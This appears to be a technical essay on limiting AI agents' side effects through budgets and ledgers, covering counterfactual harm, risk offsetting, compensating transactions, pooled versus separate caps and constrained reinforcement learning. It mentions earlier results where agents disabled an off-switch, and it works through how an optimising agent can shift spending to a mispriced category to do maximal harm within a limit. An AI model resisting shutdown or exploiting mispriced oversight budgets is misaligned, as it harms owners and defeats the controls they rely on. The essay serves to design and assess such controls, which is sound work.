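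With the truncated function, a faster website cannot offset a worse invoice search. Under present distance, the agent can still recover allowance by repairing the search, since reducing the loss from 6 points to 2 lowers the total by 4. However, the agent can also increase its own powers without using any allowance. This fits the off-switch results, where only truncated measures led the agent to disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that this contrast with the absolute measures does not hold in another test world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

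The absolute function counts gains in the agent's ability against the budget, but it also counts improvements the owner would welcome. If a present-distance ledger uses this function, the agent can recover 6 units by making the website slow again. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing every difference can hinder desirable change more than penalizing losses alone does.

How finely the designer divides the sources of value matters as much as the choice of $f$, because truncation prevents netting between sources but not within one. If one source is "the number of customers who can log in", then locking out six customers and admitting six others leaves its value unchanged, and all three functions give zero.

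### Counting harm apart from benefit

The same problem arises with averages. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are identical, but some patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it.

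Richens and colleagues compare what each person gets with what the same person would have got under a default action $\bar a$, here no treatment. If $U_a$ is the person's utility after action $a$, the expected harm $h$ and the expected benefit $b$ are

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, U_a - U_{\bar a})\big].$$

If survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, because it kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived without it. Benefit minus harm, $b - h$, always equals the change in average utility, which is 0.3 for both treatments.

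Harm here is calculated by truncating each person's loss at zero before averaging. Averaging first would hide the harm, because the default averages 0.5 and treatment 2 averages 0.8, which makes the truncated loss zero. A migration ledger could make the same mistake. Suppose 50 of 100 customer accounts are already corrupt. One script repairs 30 accounts and breaks none, while another repairs 40 and breaks 10 that had been working. Both leave 80 working accounts, so a ledger that counts only working accounts would show no difference between the scripts.

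An owner who accepts some harm for a large enough benefit can set how much benefit each unit of harm requires. Richens and colleagues propose that the agent maximise utility minus $\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is its *harm aversion*. The agent then accepts one more unit of harm only if it brings at least $1 + \lambda$ more units of benefit. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Under any finite $\lambda$, enough benefit will still justify any harm.

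Penalizing risk in general has a different effect from penalizing harm. In another of their examples, Alice has 80 dollars in the stock market, with an expected return of 100 dollars and a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the 80 dollars, or make a trade that adds 10 dollars to her return whatever happens. An assistant that penalizes the variance of her return never makes the trade, however heavily it weights variance, and with a large enough weight it cancels the investment. The trade always leaves Alice better off, so its counterfactual harm is zero. A measure based only on outcomes penalizes the assistant for variance that comes from the market.

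Measuring harm this way requires a causal model of what would have happened to each patient, because outcome statistics are the same for both treatments. This is often easier in software, where the agent can test which accounts work before it runs the script. The designer also has to choose the default. Richens and colleagues allow any suitable action or policy, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice. For an agent with an approved plan, the natural default is to carry out that plan as written.

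### When a good act can offset a risk to others

Keeping harm on its own line of the ledger leaves open whether a later good act can remove it. Philosophers have worked on a version of this question because of carbon offsets. Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when a person who raises a risk to others can make that permissible by also lowering it by the same amount. Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, sets out their answer through a boater whose trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death downstream. The boater's actions, taken together, must impose no excessive risk compared with any of these baselines:

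- *Standard baseline:* the risk people would face if the boater did none of these things. A boater who also runs an extractor that removes 100 units passes.
- *Moralized baseline:* the risk they would face if he did only what he already owed them. If the residents have paid him to extract 100 units, he cannot also count that extraction against his own trip.
- *Attributional baseline:* the risk they would face if he did nothing and the person he stopped had not acted either. If he pays his neighbour Ned to cancel an equally toxic trip and then goes boating himself, he gets no credit for stopping Ned.
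- *Combined baseline:* a mixture of the others, for cases that share their features.

The moralized baseline is easy to apply to an agent's ledger. If the approved plan already required the agent to delete its spare copies of the data, deleting them should earn it no credit. Under the attributional baseline, an agent that talked another team out of a risky change would get no credit to offset an equally risky change it then made itself.

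The repair must also protect the same people the original act put at risk. In Barry and Cullity's *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Greg pollutes one river and cleans another. The people on the first river face more risk and gain nothing from the cleaner water elsewhere. Orri Stefansson had objected that carbon offsetting is like this too, because the people harmed by the emissions will generally differ from those saved by the offset. Barry and Cullity reply with a lottery in which a random draw from a bag decides which one person will be harmed. Shaking the bag before the draw will probably change who is harmed, but it raises nobody's chance of being harmed. They argue that enough offsetting at the right time is similar, since nobody can tell in advance who will lose by it.

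That defence depends on not knowing who was harmed, and a migration agent usually has records showing whose data it damaged. If it deletes one customer's files and then improves another customer's backups, it cannot appeal to a lottery.

Timing also matters, because the risk is higher until the offset takes effect. Barry and Cullity start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions take away about six months of human life in total. If each offset takes effect a year late, and the emissions would have stayed in the air for a thousand years, the remaining harm is a thousandth of that, or about four hours. The remaining harm is this small only because emissions do their damage so slowly. Most of the damage from an exposed password can happen in the first few minutes, so an agent that changes the password an hour later has offset very little.

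Berkey accepts the standard and moralized baselines but argues that the attributional one is too strict. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin. The boater can spend 100 dollars to extract 100 units, which leaves 1,100 in the river after he and Ned have both gone boating. Or he can pay Ned 50 dollars to stay at home and spend the other 50 to extract 50 units, which leaves 1,050. Barry and Cullity's conditions permit the first choice and forbid the second, although the second costs the same and leaves the residents safer.

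Berkey proposes that the boater must spend at least what full extraction would cost, and use whatever combination of methods lowers the risk most. If no extractor exists, paying Ned cannot justify the trip, because the boater would be using Ned's intended wrong as an excuse for his own.

The objection is convincing about the river, but the stricter rule is easier to enforce in a ledger. An inspector can check whether the agent removed something harmful, whereas credit for preventing someone else's action depends on what that person would have done, so an agent could claim to have prevented almost anything. Under the stricter rule, the agent can still warn the other team about its risky change, though it earns no allowance for doing so.

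### Refunds and compensating actions

Database designers developed practical tools for undoing effects. If a long transaction locks its data until it finishes, everyone else who needs that data has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a transaction into shorter ones that can interleave with other work. If any part of the *saga* fails, the system runs *compensating transactions* to amend the partly finished work. In a saga that books a trip, for example, cancelling the flight is the compensating transaction for reserving it.

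A compensating action often doesn't undo all the effects of the original one. Cancelling a flight, for example, may not bring back the whole fare. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, gives the example of a company that sends a customer a letter in error, then phones to ask the customer to ignore it. The call may prevent the harm, but the customer has still read the letter. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe a shop that takes back goods it has sold. By then the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop has to decide whether to reverse those too.

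Korth and colleagues judge a compensation by comparing its result with a hypothetical history in which the original transaction never happened but the transactions that depended on it did. This is a better test for a refund than whether the old state has been restored. Suppose a colleague adds a line to the configuration file after the agent has edited it. If the agent then restores its saved copy, the file matches the plan but the colleague's line is gone. A ledger that compared the file with the plan would give the agent a full refund despite that loss. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for builders of cloud software, warns that restoring the original state can overwrite concurrent changes.

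A refund rule can build in these lessons by paying only for verified recovery of the same effect. Suppose an action causes a loss $L_0$ in category $i$, and a check after the repair finds that $L_1$ remains. The refund is

$$w_i \,(L_0 - L_1), \qquad 0 \le L_1 \le L_0,$$

so a charge of $w_i L_1$ for the remaining loss stays on the account. Improvements in other categories do not enter the formula, and the refund can never exceed the original charge. The agent therefore cannot earn allowance by causing damage and repairing it.

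At the rates used for the migration, an unplanned server reservation of 600 dollars uses 6 units. If the agent cancels it and the provider returns 450 dollars, the ledger refunds 4.5 units and the other 1.5 remain charged. An unplanned message to a supplier uses 5 units, and the ledger refunds none of them after a correction because the supplier has still read the original. Charging another 5 units for the correction would discourage the agent from sending it. An owner could waive the second charge for a correction that names the original message, while keeping the first.

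The agent should not decide how much it has recovered. *SagaLLM* (2025) adapts sagas to language-model agents and uses saved inputs, outputs and context to work out what each compensating action must reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on prompting a language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, and the model may invent them. An invented repair would do more damage in a ledger that gives refunds, because the agent would spend allowance it had never recovered. Compensating actions can also fail and run again, so Microsoft advises designing them to be safe to repeat. The ledger likewise needs to give only one refund per effect, however many times the repair runs.

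The agent also should not get a refund just because an action is reversible in principle. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions would restore the initial state (*POLAR*, 2026). That sequence may be long or expensive, and the agent may never carry it out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires explicit permission in advance for actions that cannot be undone, and Microsoft recommends leaving them until every critical check has passed.

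Research on agents rarely includes the mechanisms a refund would depend on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined had any way to roll back a change. None of them scored how well an agent undoes its tools' side effects after its authority has lapsed, as when a migration agent discovers a mistake after its access has expired.

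## How an agent shifts spending between categories under one limit

An agent can shift spending from one category to another without undoing any deviation, so refund rules don't prevent this. How much it shifts depends on which deviations help its task most per unit of allowance. The calculations below assume the agent optimises perfectly. A language-model agent will be less exact, but the owner's worst case covers everything the limit allows, so it doesn't depend on the agent's skill or motives.

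### Where the agent spends its next unit

Write $b_i(d_i)$ for the benefit to the task from an amount $d_i$ of deviation in category $i$. With prices $w_i$ and a budget of $B$ units, the agent's problem is

$$\max_{d \ge 0} \; \sum_i b_i(d_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i d_i \le B.$$

Suppose the agent has planned how to use the whole budget and considers moving one unit from category $i$ to category $j$. It gives up $1/w_i$ natural units of the one and gets $1/w_j$ natural units of the other. If $b_i'$ is the benefit of one more natural unit, the move changes the total benefit by about

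$$\frac{b_j'(d_j)}{w_j} - \frac{b_i'(d_i)}{w_i}.$$

The agent keeps moving budget as long as this difference is positive. It stops when the benefit per unit of charge is the same in every category it uses:

$$\frac{b_i'(d_i)}{w_i} = \mu \quad \text{for every } i \text{ with } d_i > 0,$$

and no higher than $\mu$ in the categories it leaves alone. The number $\mu$ is what one more unit of budget would be worth to the agent. Harm to the owner appears nowhere in this condition, so it influences the agent's choice only through the prices.

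A balanced mix requires benefits that diminish as the amounts grow. If every file change helps as much as the one before, and so does every message, the benefit per unit of budget stays constant in each category, and the agent puts the whole budget into the category where it is highest.

The server migration example shows how much harm this can do. The prices below come from the original example, and the benefits and harms are again invented.

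| One unit of | Charge | Benefit | Benefit per budget unit | Harm | Harm per budget unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned file changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overspend (100 dollars) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unplanned messages | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 20 | 4 |

The owner expects 50 file changes, 3,000 dollars of overspend and 4 messages, which bring a benefit of 50 + 30 + 32 = 112 and do harm of 50 + 30 + 80 = 160. The agent gets more benefit per unit of budget from messages, so it spends all 100 units on 20 of them. The benefit rises to 160 and the harm to 400, so the owner suffers five extra points of harm for each extra point of benefit. The ledger still shows the run as within budget.

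Trading can also help the owner by increasing benefit and reducing harm. If a message brought a benefit of only 4, or 0.8 per budget unit, the agent would send none and use the budget for overspend and file changes. It would get a benefit of 100 and do harm of 100. Under separate caps at the expected amounts, it would still send its 4 messages, because the allowance for them has no other use, and it would get a benefit of 96 and do harm of 160.

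With constant benefits, the agent switches abruptly from sending no messages to sending 20 when the benefit per message rises above 5, which quadruples the harm. An owner who watched a few runs in which messages were slightly less useful than file edits would learn little about the next run.

The bad outcome may be more common than the good one. If the owner charges too few budget units for a category, both the benefit and the harm per unit go up. The same error therefore makes the category more attractive to the agent and more dangerous to the owner, even if the agent doesn't want the harm or know about it.

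Diminishing benefits make the shift smaller, because the agent no longer puts everything into one category. Suppose the first message brings a benefit of 8 and each further one brings 0.4 less than the one before. The eighth brings 5.2, more than the 5 that the agent would get from five file changes, but the ninth brings only 4.8. The agent therefore sends eight messages and divides the remaining 60 units between files and overspend. Compared with the expected mix, the benefit rises by 3.2, from 109.6 to 112.8, and the harm rises by 60, from 160 to 220.

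### How much harm the limit allows

Now suppose that harm is linear, so that each natural unit in category $i$ does harm $h_i$ no matter how many came before. The total harm is

$$\sum_i h_i d_i = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{w_i} \, w_i d_i \;\le\; \max_i \frac{h_i}{w_i} \, \sum_i w_i d_i \;\le\; B \, \max_i \frac{h_i}{w_i}.$$

An agent does the most harm by spending its whole budget in the category with the highest ratio of harm to charge. The harm is then the budget multiplied by that ratio, which for the migration is 100 × 4 = 400. The agent was only trying to finish its task, but it did as much damage as a saboteur could have done within the same limit, because the category that helped it most also had the highest ratio.

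This bound depends only on the largest ratio. If an owner weights nine categories carefully and one carelessly, the careless weight alone determines the worst case.

Separate caps can never have a higher maximum than a pool if they use the same total. The migration pool permitted everything its separate caps did, and the same is true for any caps $c_i$ with $\sum_i w_i c_i \le B$. A run that obeys them has

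$$\sum_i w_i d_i \le \sum_i w_i c_i \le B,$$

so the worst run the caps allow is also open to an agent under the pool. This holds for any way of measuring harm, linear or not. By the same argument, the best run for the task under the pool is at least as good as the best run under the caps. The pool can never yield less task benefit, given an agent that finds the best run.

Both results compare rules with the same nominal total, which favours the pool on benefit. An owner may care more about the worst harm than about the number of budget units, and could set either rule to keep that harm acceptable.

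| Rule | Highest task benefit | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of 100 units | 160 | 400 |
| Caps at the expected amounts | 112 | 160 |
| Pool of 40 units | 64 | 160 |
| Caps at 2.5 times the expected amounts | 280 | 400 |

An owner who can tolerate harm of 160 gets a benefit of 112 with caps, but only 64 with a pool, which has to shrink to 40 units. At a tolerance of 400, the benefits are 280 and 160. When a pool's weights don't reflect how harmful each category is, the owner must make the pool small enough that the harm stays tolerable even if the agent spends the whole pool on the worst category. This also reduces the allowance for harmless categories.

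### When the prices are right

The pool's disadvantage disappears if charges are proportional to harm. Set $w_i = k h_i$ for some constant $k$, and the total harm becomes

$$\sum_i h_i d_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i w_i d_i \le \frac{B}{k}.$$

Every mix with the same total charge now does the same harm, so the owner has no reason to care which one the agent picks.

For the migration, this means charging 20 units for a message instead of 5. The expected mix then uses 50 + 30 + 80 = 160 units, so the owner sets the budget at 160. A message now brings only 0.4 of benefit per unit, so the agent spends the whole budget on file changes and overspend, which gives a benefit of 160 and harm of 160. The caps still give a benefit of 112 and harm of 160. With correct charges, the pool allows no more harm than the caps and gives 48 more points of benefit, which is the best argument for pooling. This result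 assumes that the migration has enough useful file changes and purchases to absorb 160 units.

The argument depends on accurate charges. If the owner meant one budget unit to stand for one point of harm, the original pool should have kept harm to 100, but it can exceed that by 300. Caps at the expected amounts can exceed it by only 60, because the cap on messages limits the effect of the wrong charge. The gap widens as categories are added. If ten categories have equal shares of the budget and one is charged at a quarter of its true harm, caps limit the agent to (9 + 4)/10 = 1.3 times the intended harm, while a pool allows up to 4 times. Since charges in agent ledgers are estimates, an owner with a long list of categories should expect at least one charge to be badly wrong.

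A charge per unit that is right for the expected amount can be too low for larger amounts if harm grows faster than the amount. For example, a supplier may ignore four odd messages but cancel the contract after twenty. Suppose that $m$ messages together do harm of $1.25m^2$, instead of the earlier figure of 20 per message. Four messages then do harm of 20, which matches their charge of 5 each, but twenty messages do harm of 500 for a charge of only 100. A pooled budget encourages this kind of concentration, and pollution markets have a similar problem when emissions gather in one place.

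The owner could raise the charge for every message to about 11.2 units, which is enough to keep the worst harm from a 100-unit pool at 100. Four messages would then use about 45 units, although they do harm of only 20. The safe charge also rises with the size of the pool, to about 15.8 units for a pool of 200, because a larger budget allows more messages and each one does more harm than the last.

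A rising charge works better. If the ledger charges 1.25 units for the first message, 3.75 for the second, 6.25 for the third and so on, the total charge for messages always equals the harm they do. Four messages still use 20 units, and 100 units allow only eight. This works as long as the harm from one category doesn't depend on what happens in another. A sum of separate charges can't represent a danger that comes from a combination, which is why Parkinson and colleagues keep their ceiling separate from the budget.

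The error is much smaller if harm grows more slowly than the amount. Suppose $m$ messages do harm of $10\sqrt{m}$, which again gives 20 for four messages, and suppose the other two categories do harm equal to their charges. With 100 units, the agent does the most harm by sending one message and spending the rest on the other categories, for a total of 105. Twenty messages do harm of only about 45. An owner who doesn't know exactly how harm grows should therefore worry mainly about categories where each repeated action does more harm than the last.

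### The same choice in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the standard model for this problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent observes the state of its world and takes an action, then receives a reward and one or more costs. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average while keeping each average cost within a limit. If $R$ is the total reward from a run and $C_i$ is its total cost of kind $i$, the problem is

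$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_i] \le c_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

These caps are separate. To pool the costs, the designer adds them together before the agent sees them and sets one limit on the sum.

A common way to train such an agent is to turn each limit into a penalty. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(\mathbb{E}[C_i] - c_i\big),$$

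and the training program adjusts the weights $\lambda_i$, known as *Lagrange multipliers*. It raises a weight when the agent exceeds that limit and lowers it when the agent has room to spare. With a pooled cost there is only one weight, $\lambda$, and a natural unit in category $i$ carries a penalty of $\lambda w_i$. Training can make all deviations more or less expensive together, but the ratio between any two of them stays at the exchange rate the designer chose. Separate caps let training find the ratio. If the agent has no use for its file allowance, the penalty on files can fall to zero while the penalty on messages stays high.

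A limit on an average also pools spending across runs, so a run well under budget can offset one that exceeds it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that this makes rare catastrophes acceptable. They instead limit the average amount by which runs exceed the budget, so that staying under budget in one run does not offset an excess in another.

The two kinds of limit were compared in CarGoal1, a task in which a simulated car has to reach goals while avoiding areas that add to its cost. The budget was 25. An agent trained with a limit on its average cost averaged 24.4, but it exceeded the budget in 36% of its runs, with an average cost of 46 in those runs. The agent with a limit on excess cost exceeded the budget in 9% of runs, with an average of 31 in those runs, and its reward was only slightly lower, at 33.3 against 34.0. The owner of a migration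 agent has only one migration, so a limit that holds on average over thousands of runs would give them little assurance.

### One cost or three in CarGoal2

CarGoal2, a harder version of the task, allows a comparison between one limit and several. Both tasks belong to Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning methods. The official cost in CarGoal2 combines entering hazardous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion into a single number. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained one version of their agent on this single cost. In another version, each component had its own limit, running total, cost estimate and Lagrange multiplier. Both versions trained for three million steps. The finished agent took its limits as input, so it could run under many budgets without retraining.

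With all three caps at zero, the agent got almost nothing done. Raising one cap at a time mostly raised the matching cost.

| Caps (hazards, contact, motion) | Return | Hazard cost | Contact cost | Motion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.17 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.99 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |

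"Return" is the total reward. The agent did not use up the vase-contact cap when it had one, because it rarely touches vases anyway. It also did not strictly obey the caps of zero, so the caps are training targets that an agent can miss, unlike limits enforced by a ledger that blocks actions.

The last row complicates the simple model of the agent's problem. Raising the hazard cap alone added 2.7 to the return and raising the motion cap alone added 6.9, but raising both added 13.6. An allowance in one category was worth more when the agent also had an allowance in the other, perhaps because a direct route to the goal often passes both hazards and vases. The condition of equal benefit per unit of charge still applies, but the benefit of one more unit in either category depends on how much the agent spends in both. An agent facing this task therefore has less reason to spend its whole budget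 in one category than the migration agent had with its 20 messages.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires highlight a comparison that favours separate limits. With three caps of 15, the agent got a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. With one cost, it got a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure.

However, those figures come from different budgets. Three caps of 15 allow up to 45 in total, while the single-cost agent had a budget of 25. The full results include comparisons between closer budgets.

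| Limit | Nominal total | Return | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One budget of 15 | 15 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Three caps of 5 | 15 | 5.24 | 2.82 |
| One budget of 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| Three caps of 10 | 30 | 10.55 | 6.26 |
| Three caps of 15 | 45 | 14.15 | 12.45 |
| Three caps of 25 | 75 | 16.36 | 27.85 |

At a nominal total of 15, the single budget gave nearly twice the return of the separate caps, at two and a half times the cost. Both differences are in the direction the containment argument predicts, since the pool leaves the agent more room. The nominal total overstates what the caps allow, because an agent that hardly ever touches vases leaves almost a third of it unused. When setups with similar actual costs are compared, three caps of 10 gave a return of 10.55 at a cost of 6.26, and a single budget of 15 gave 9.8 at a cost of 7.0. The caps did slightly better, but the confidence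 intervals overlap.

The two agents also had different information. The agent with three limits learned a separate cost estimate for each component, so it could distinguish the cost of a hazard from that of a moving vase. The single-cost agent received only the sum. Some of the three-limit agent's advantage may therefore come from better information, which a designer could also give to an agent under a pooled limit.

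Training seems to matter more than either rule. One comparison agent, with a single cost and a limit of 15 on its average, got a return of 18.1 at a total cost of 22.1. Its return was almost 4 points higher than the return from three caps of 15, and its average cost is probably within the benchmark's limit of 25, although the confidence interval extends above it. A single limit evidently doesn't prevent a high return in this task. The single-cost agent with 12.5 either had not found the best behaviour its budget allowed or had avoided it because of the stricter limit on excess cost.

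Results from two other tasks are less striking. In CarButton2, three caps of 15 gave a return of 5.64 at a cost of 16.86, and one budget of 25 gave 4.7 at 16.0. In CarPush2, which has only two cost components, two caps of 15 gave a return of 5.16 at a cost of 9.42, and one budget of 25 gave 5.3 at 12.4. The nominal totals are closest in CarPush2, at 30 and 25, and the returns are nearly equal.

More fundamentally, none of these tasks can settle whether pooling is dangerous, because the benchmark measures harm by the official cost, which is also what the single-cost agent's budget limits. The exchange rates are therefore correct by definition. Swapping a vase for a hazard can't make the measured harm worse, just as no trade could hurt the migration's owner once a message counted for 20 units. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also report no breakdown of the single-cost agent's spending, so it is unclear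 whether the agent shifted between categories at all. (Under three caps of 15, the components add up to 13.29, but the official total is 12.45, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Testing the danger would require training an agent on one set of exchange rates and scoring it on another, with the same information and the same worst-case harm under both rules.

### Keeping enough budget to finish

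An agent that shifts its spending freely may also run out at a bad moment. Suppose the migration agent has 10 units left. Switching off the old login service uses 1 unit but then requires at least three unplanned messages to customers, at 5 units each. A ledger that checks only the next charge allows the switch-off and the first message but blocks the second, leaving some customers locked out and uninformed.

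Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, propose a check that looks ahead. They add the remaining budget $\delta$ to the agent's description of its state. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the method estimates $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest future cost the agent could expect if it took that action and then did everything possible to save. The agent may choose only actions with

$$Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta.$$

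The switch-off has a lowest future cost of 1 + 15 = 16, so the check rules it out while the agent has only 10 units. After each action, the budget $\delta$ becomes $(\delta - c)/\gamma$, where $c$ is the cost just incurred and $\gamma$ discounts later costs. The lowest-cost estimate doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent can pursue its task using the remaining actions without balancing reward against a changing penalty.

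Subtracting the exact amount an action uses works only when outcomes are predictable. For example, an action might use no units half the time and 16 the other half. It uses 8 on average, so an agent with 10 units left may take it, and in the bad case it ends up 6 units over the limit with no safe action left. When outcomes are random, Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity, which keeps the *expected* total within the limit but still allows individual runs to exceed it.

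Their agent learns from a fixed set of past records, which suits tasks where practice is dangerous. They report that the method matched or beat earlier ones while staying safe, both on standard benchmarks and on a test that used recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The method needs a good estimate of the lowest future cost, and a one-off server migration may have few past records from which to learn it.

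The check prevents an agent from stranding itself but does not affect trading. An agent can still send 20 messages at 5 units each, because each one fits within the remaining budget. Limiting the mix requires a separate budget for each category, and Brahmanage and Kumar note that their state can hold a vector of budgets as easily as a single number.

With a vector of separate caps, checking each category by itself is not enough. Suppose that after some action the agent could finish the job with either three more messages or fifteen more file changes, and it has room for one message and five file changes. Both checks pass, because the lowest possible number of further messages is zero, and so is the lowest possible number of further file changes. Yet neither way of finishing fits within both caps. A check against a pooled limit would fail, since either way of finishing uses 15 units and the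 agent has only 10. A designer who chooses separate caps has to check whether a single plan can satisfy all of them together.

### Training under several limits

Separate limits also make learning harder. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of this difficulty to how the limits interact. For each limit, training computes a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the agent to change the cost it restricts. Two limits are *redundant* if their gradients point in almost the same direction and *conflicting* if they point in nearly opposite directions. In one example, a car must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. Steering back into the lane also avoids another car, so those two limits are redundant at that moment, while the minimum speed conflicts with staying in the lane.

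In principle, averaging the gradients should lead to the best policy even when limits are redundant or conflicting. In practice, Yao and colleagues argue, redundant limits make a learning agent too cautious because it counts the same danger more than once, and conflicting limits can keep it from improving beyond mediocre behaviour. Results can also depend heavily on the multipliers' starting values and on how fast they change. Their method goes through the limits in random order, skips any that are redundant or conflicting with those already selected, and uses one of the remaining gradients for each update. They report better safety and higher reward in simulated robot tasks.

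A single budget avoids the conflict between multipliers, but Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) found in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* that agents trained under one fixed budget also tend to get stuck, either well below the limit with a poor reward or above it. Their method changes the budget during training, alternating between maximizing reward within the current budget and minimizing cost while preserving that reward.

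Redundant categories do more lasting damage in a pool. Suppose the migration ledger charges for both files changed and lines changed. Under separate caps, the looser of the two limits may never matter, so the best policy stays the same. In a pool, the ledger charges every edit twice but a message only once. This shifts the tradeoff in favour of messages, and further training won't correct it.

These training problems matter less when outside software enforces a language-model agent's budget. The software can check three totals against three caps as easily as one sum against one limit, and the caps hold without the agent learning any multipliers. The agent still has to plan around the caps, though, and one that plans badly may use up its message allowance early and leave the job unfinished.

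## Setting charges in budgets for language-model agents

The category whose charge is lowest relative to its harm determines the worst case under a pooled budget, so an owner needs to know how the charges are set. Four designs from 2026 use different methods to convert the unlike actions of language-model agents into one unit. They charge for every risky action, planned or not. An owner with an approved plan could apply the same charges only to unplanned actions.

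### Scoring irreversibility from 0 to 1

Sahoo's design for military agents is the simplest. It adds up the irreversibility scores of an agent's actions and pauses the agent when the total reaches the commander's limit. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting a weapons release scores 1. The score also depends on how much the action affects.

In Sahoo's worked scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25. The individual budgets total 40, so the group budget would run out first if every drone were busy.

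The ceiling of 1 limits the exchange rates a designer can choose. If one weapons release should count for as much as a thousand stray emails, each email has to score 0.001, and then five thousand emails fit into a budget of 5. The check also comes one action late, so an agent that has used 4.9 units can take an action that scores 1 and pause only when the total is already 5.9. However, Sahoo requires agents to show their planned tool calls with the projected total, which gives the commander a chance to notice the overrun beforehand.

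Sahoo counts irreversible actions against a shared budget that excludes other problems. The remaining budget is one of six measures of how well the commander controls the agents, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. The scenario is an illustration, not an experiment, so there is no evidence yet on whether such scores would correspond to harm.

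### Charging for the loss that remains

Mohammadi objects that simply adding up such scores works for a few closely supervised agents but not for a large fleet whose losses can rise together. The alternative design charges for the loss that will probably remain after every available refund, cancellation and repair. Because that loss is uncertain, the charge is set at a high percentile of the possible losses. At the 95th percentile, the actual loss should stay within the charge 95 times in 100.

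In the simulation of fifty purchasing agents, an order of value $v$ loses $v(1-r)$, where the recovered share $r$ is random and averages 0.75. An order loses a quarter of its value on average and 52% at the 95th percentile. At that 52% rate, an order for 15,000 dollars, roughly the median, uses 7,800 dollars of the 250,000-dollar budget. The simulated day has 1,000 time steps, including a price alert that lasts 50 steps. On average, the agents propose about 24 orders in the calm periods and 125 during the alert.

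The ledger first *reserves* the charge for each order in the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the company, and refuses the order if any account has too little allowance left. This keeps two agents from using the same allowance at once. The ledger *confirms* the charge when the order goes through. If the agent drops the order or successfully reverses it, the ledger *cancels* the charge and returns the allowance. The agent never sets its own charge. A trusted registry identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, and charges any action it does not recognise at the highest rate that could apply.

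A full ledger holds $250,000 of charges, which covers orders worth about $481,000. Those orders lose about $120,000 on average, which is why exposure settled near half the limit. None of the 300 runs overdrew, so the true overdraft rate is probably below 1.3%. A rule that halted the fleet only after losses had reached the limit did worse. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were reported instantly and at 2.2 times when they were reported 50 steps late.

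The 1.8-fold gain over a face-value cap came from a mixture of refundable and final orders. Charging by type also let the fleet carry out 1.7 times as much business as it did under the strongest cap that did not distinguish types. As the types became more alike, the gain fell to 1.2-fold.

This rule provides safety but loses business. The ledger let through all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during it, and later orders had to wait for the next budget period. When a human authority could approve up to 50 extra orders per period, 93% of the business after the alert went ahead, but exposure rose by $75,000. Those approvals came out of a separate allocation, so the ordinary budget stayed the same. In another test, one workflow used up the company's budget and cut a well-behaved workflow to 48% of its normal activity. A sub-budget raised that to 89%.

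### When the charges are wrong

When charges were set at half their correct level, 32% of runs overdrew. Each order was charged 26% of its value and lost 25% on average, so a full ledger had an expected loss of 96% of the limit, and ordinary variation pushed many runs over. Doubling the budget has the same arithmetic effect as halving the charges, and it caused overdraws in up to 33% of runs.

With charges at four times their correct level, the fleet carried out only 5% of the business it proposed. Mohammadi recommends setting charges too high when in doubt, because an owner will soon notice agents that get almost nothing done, whereas if charges are too low, the ledger looks normal until losses occur.

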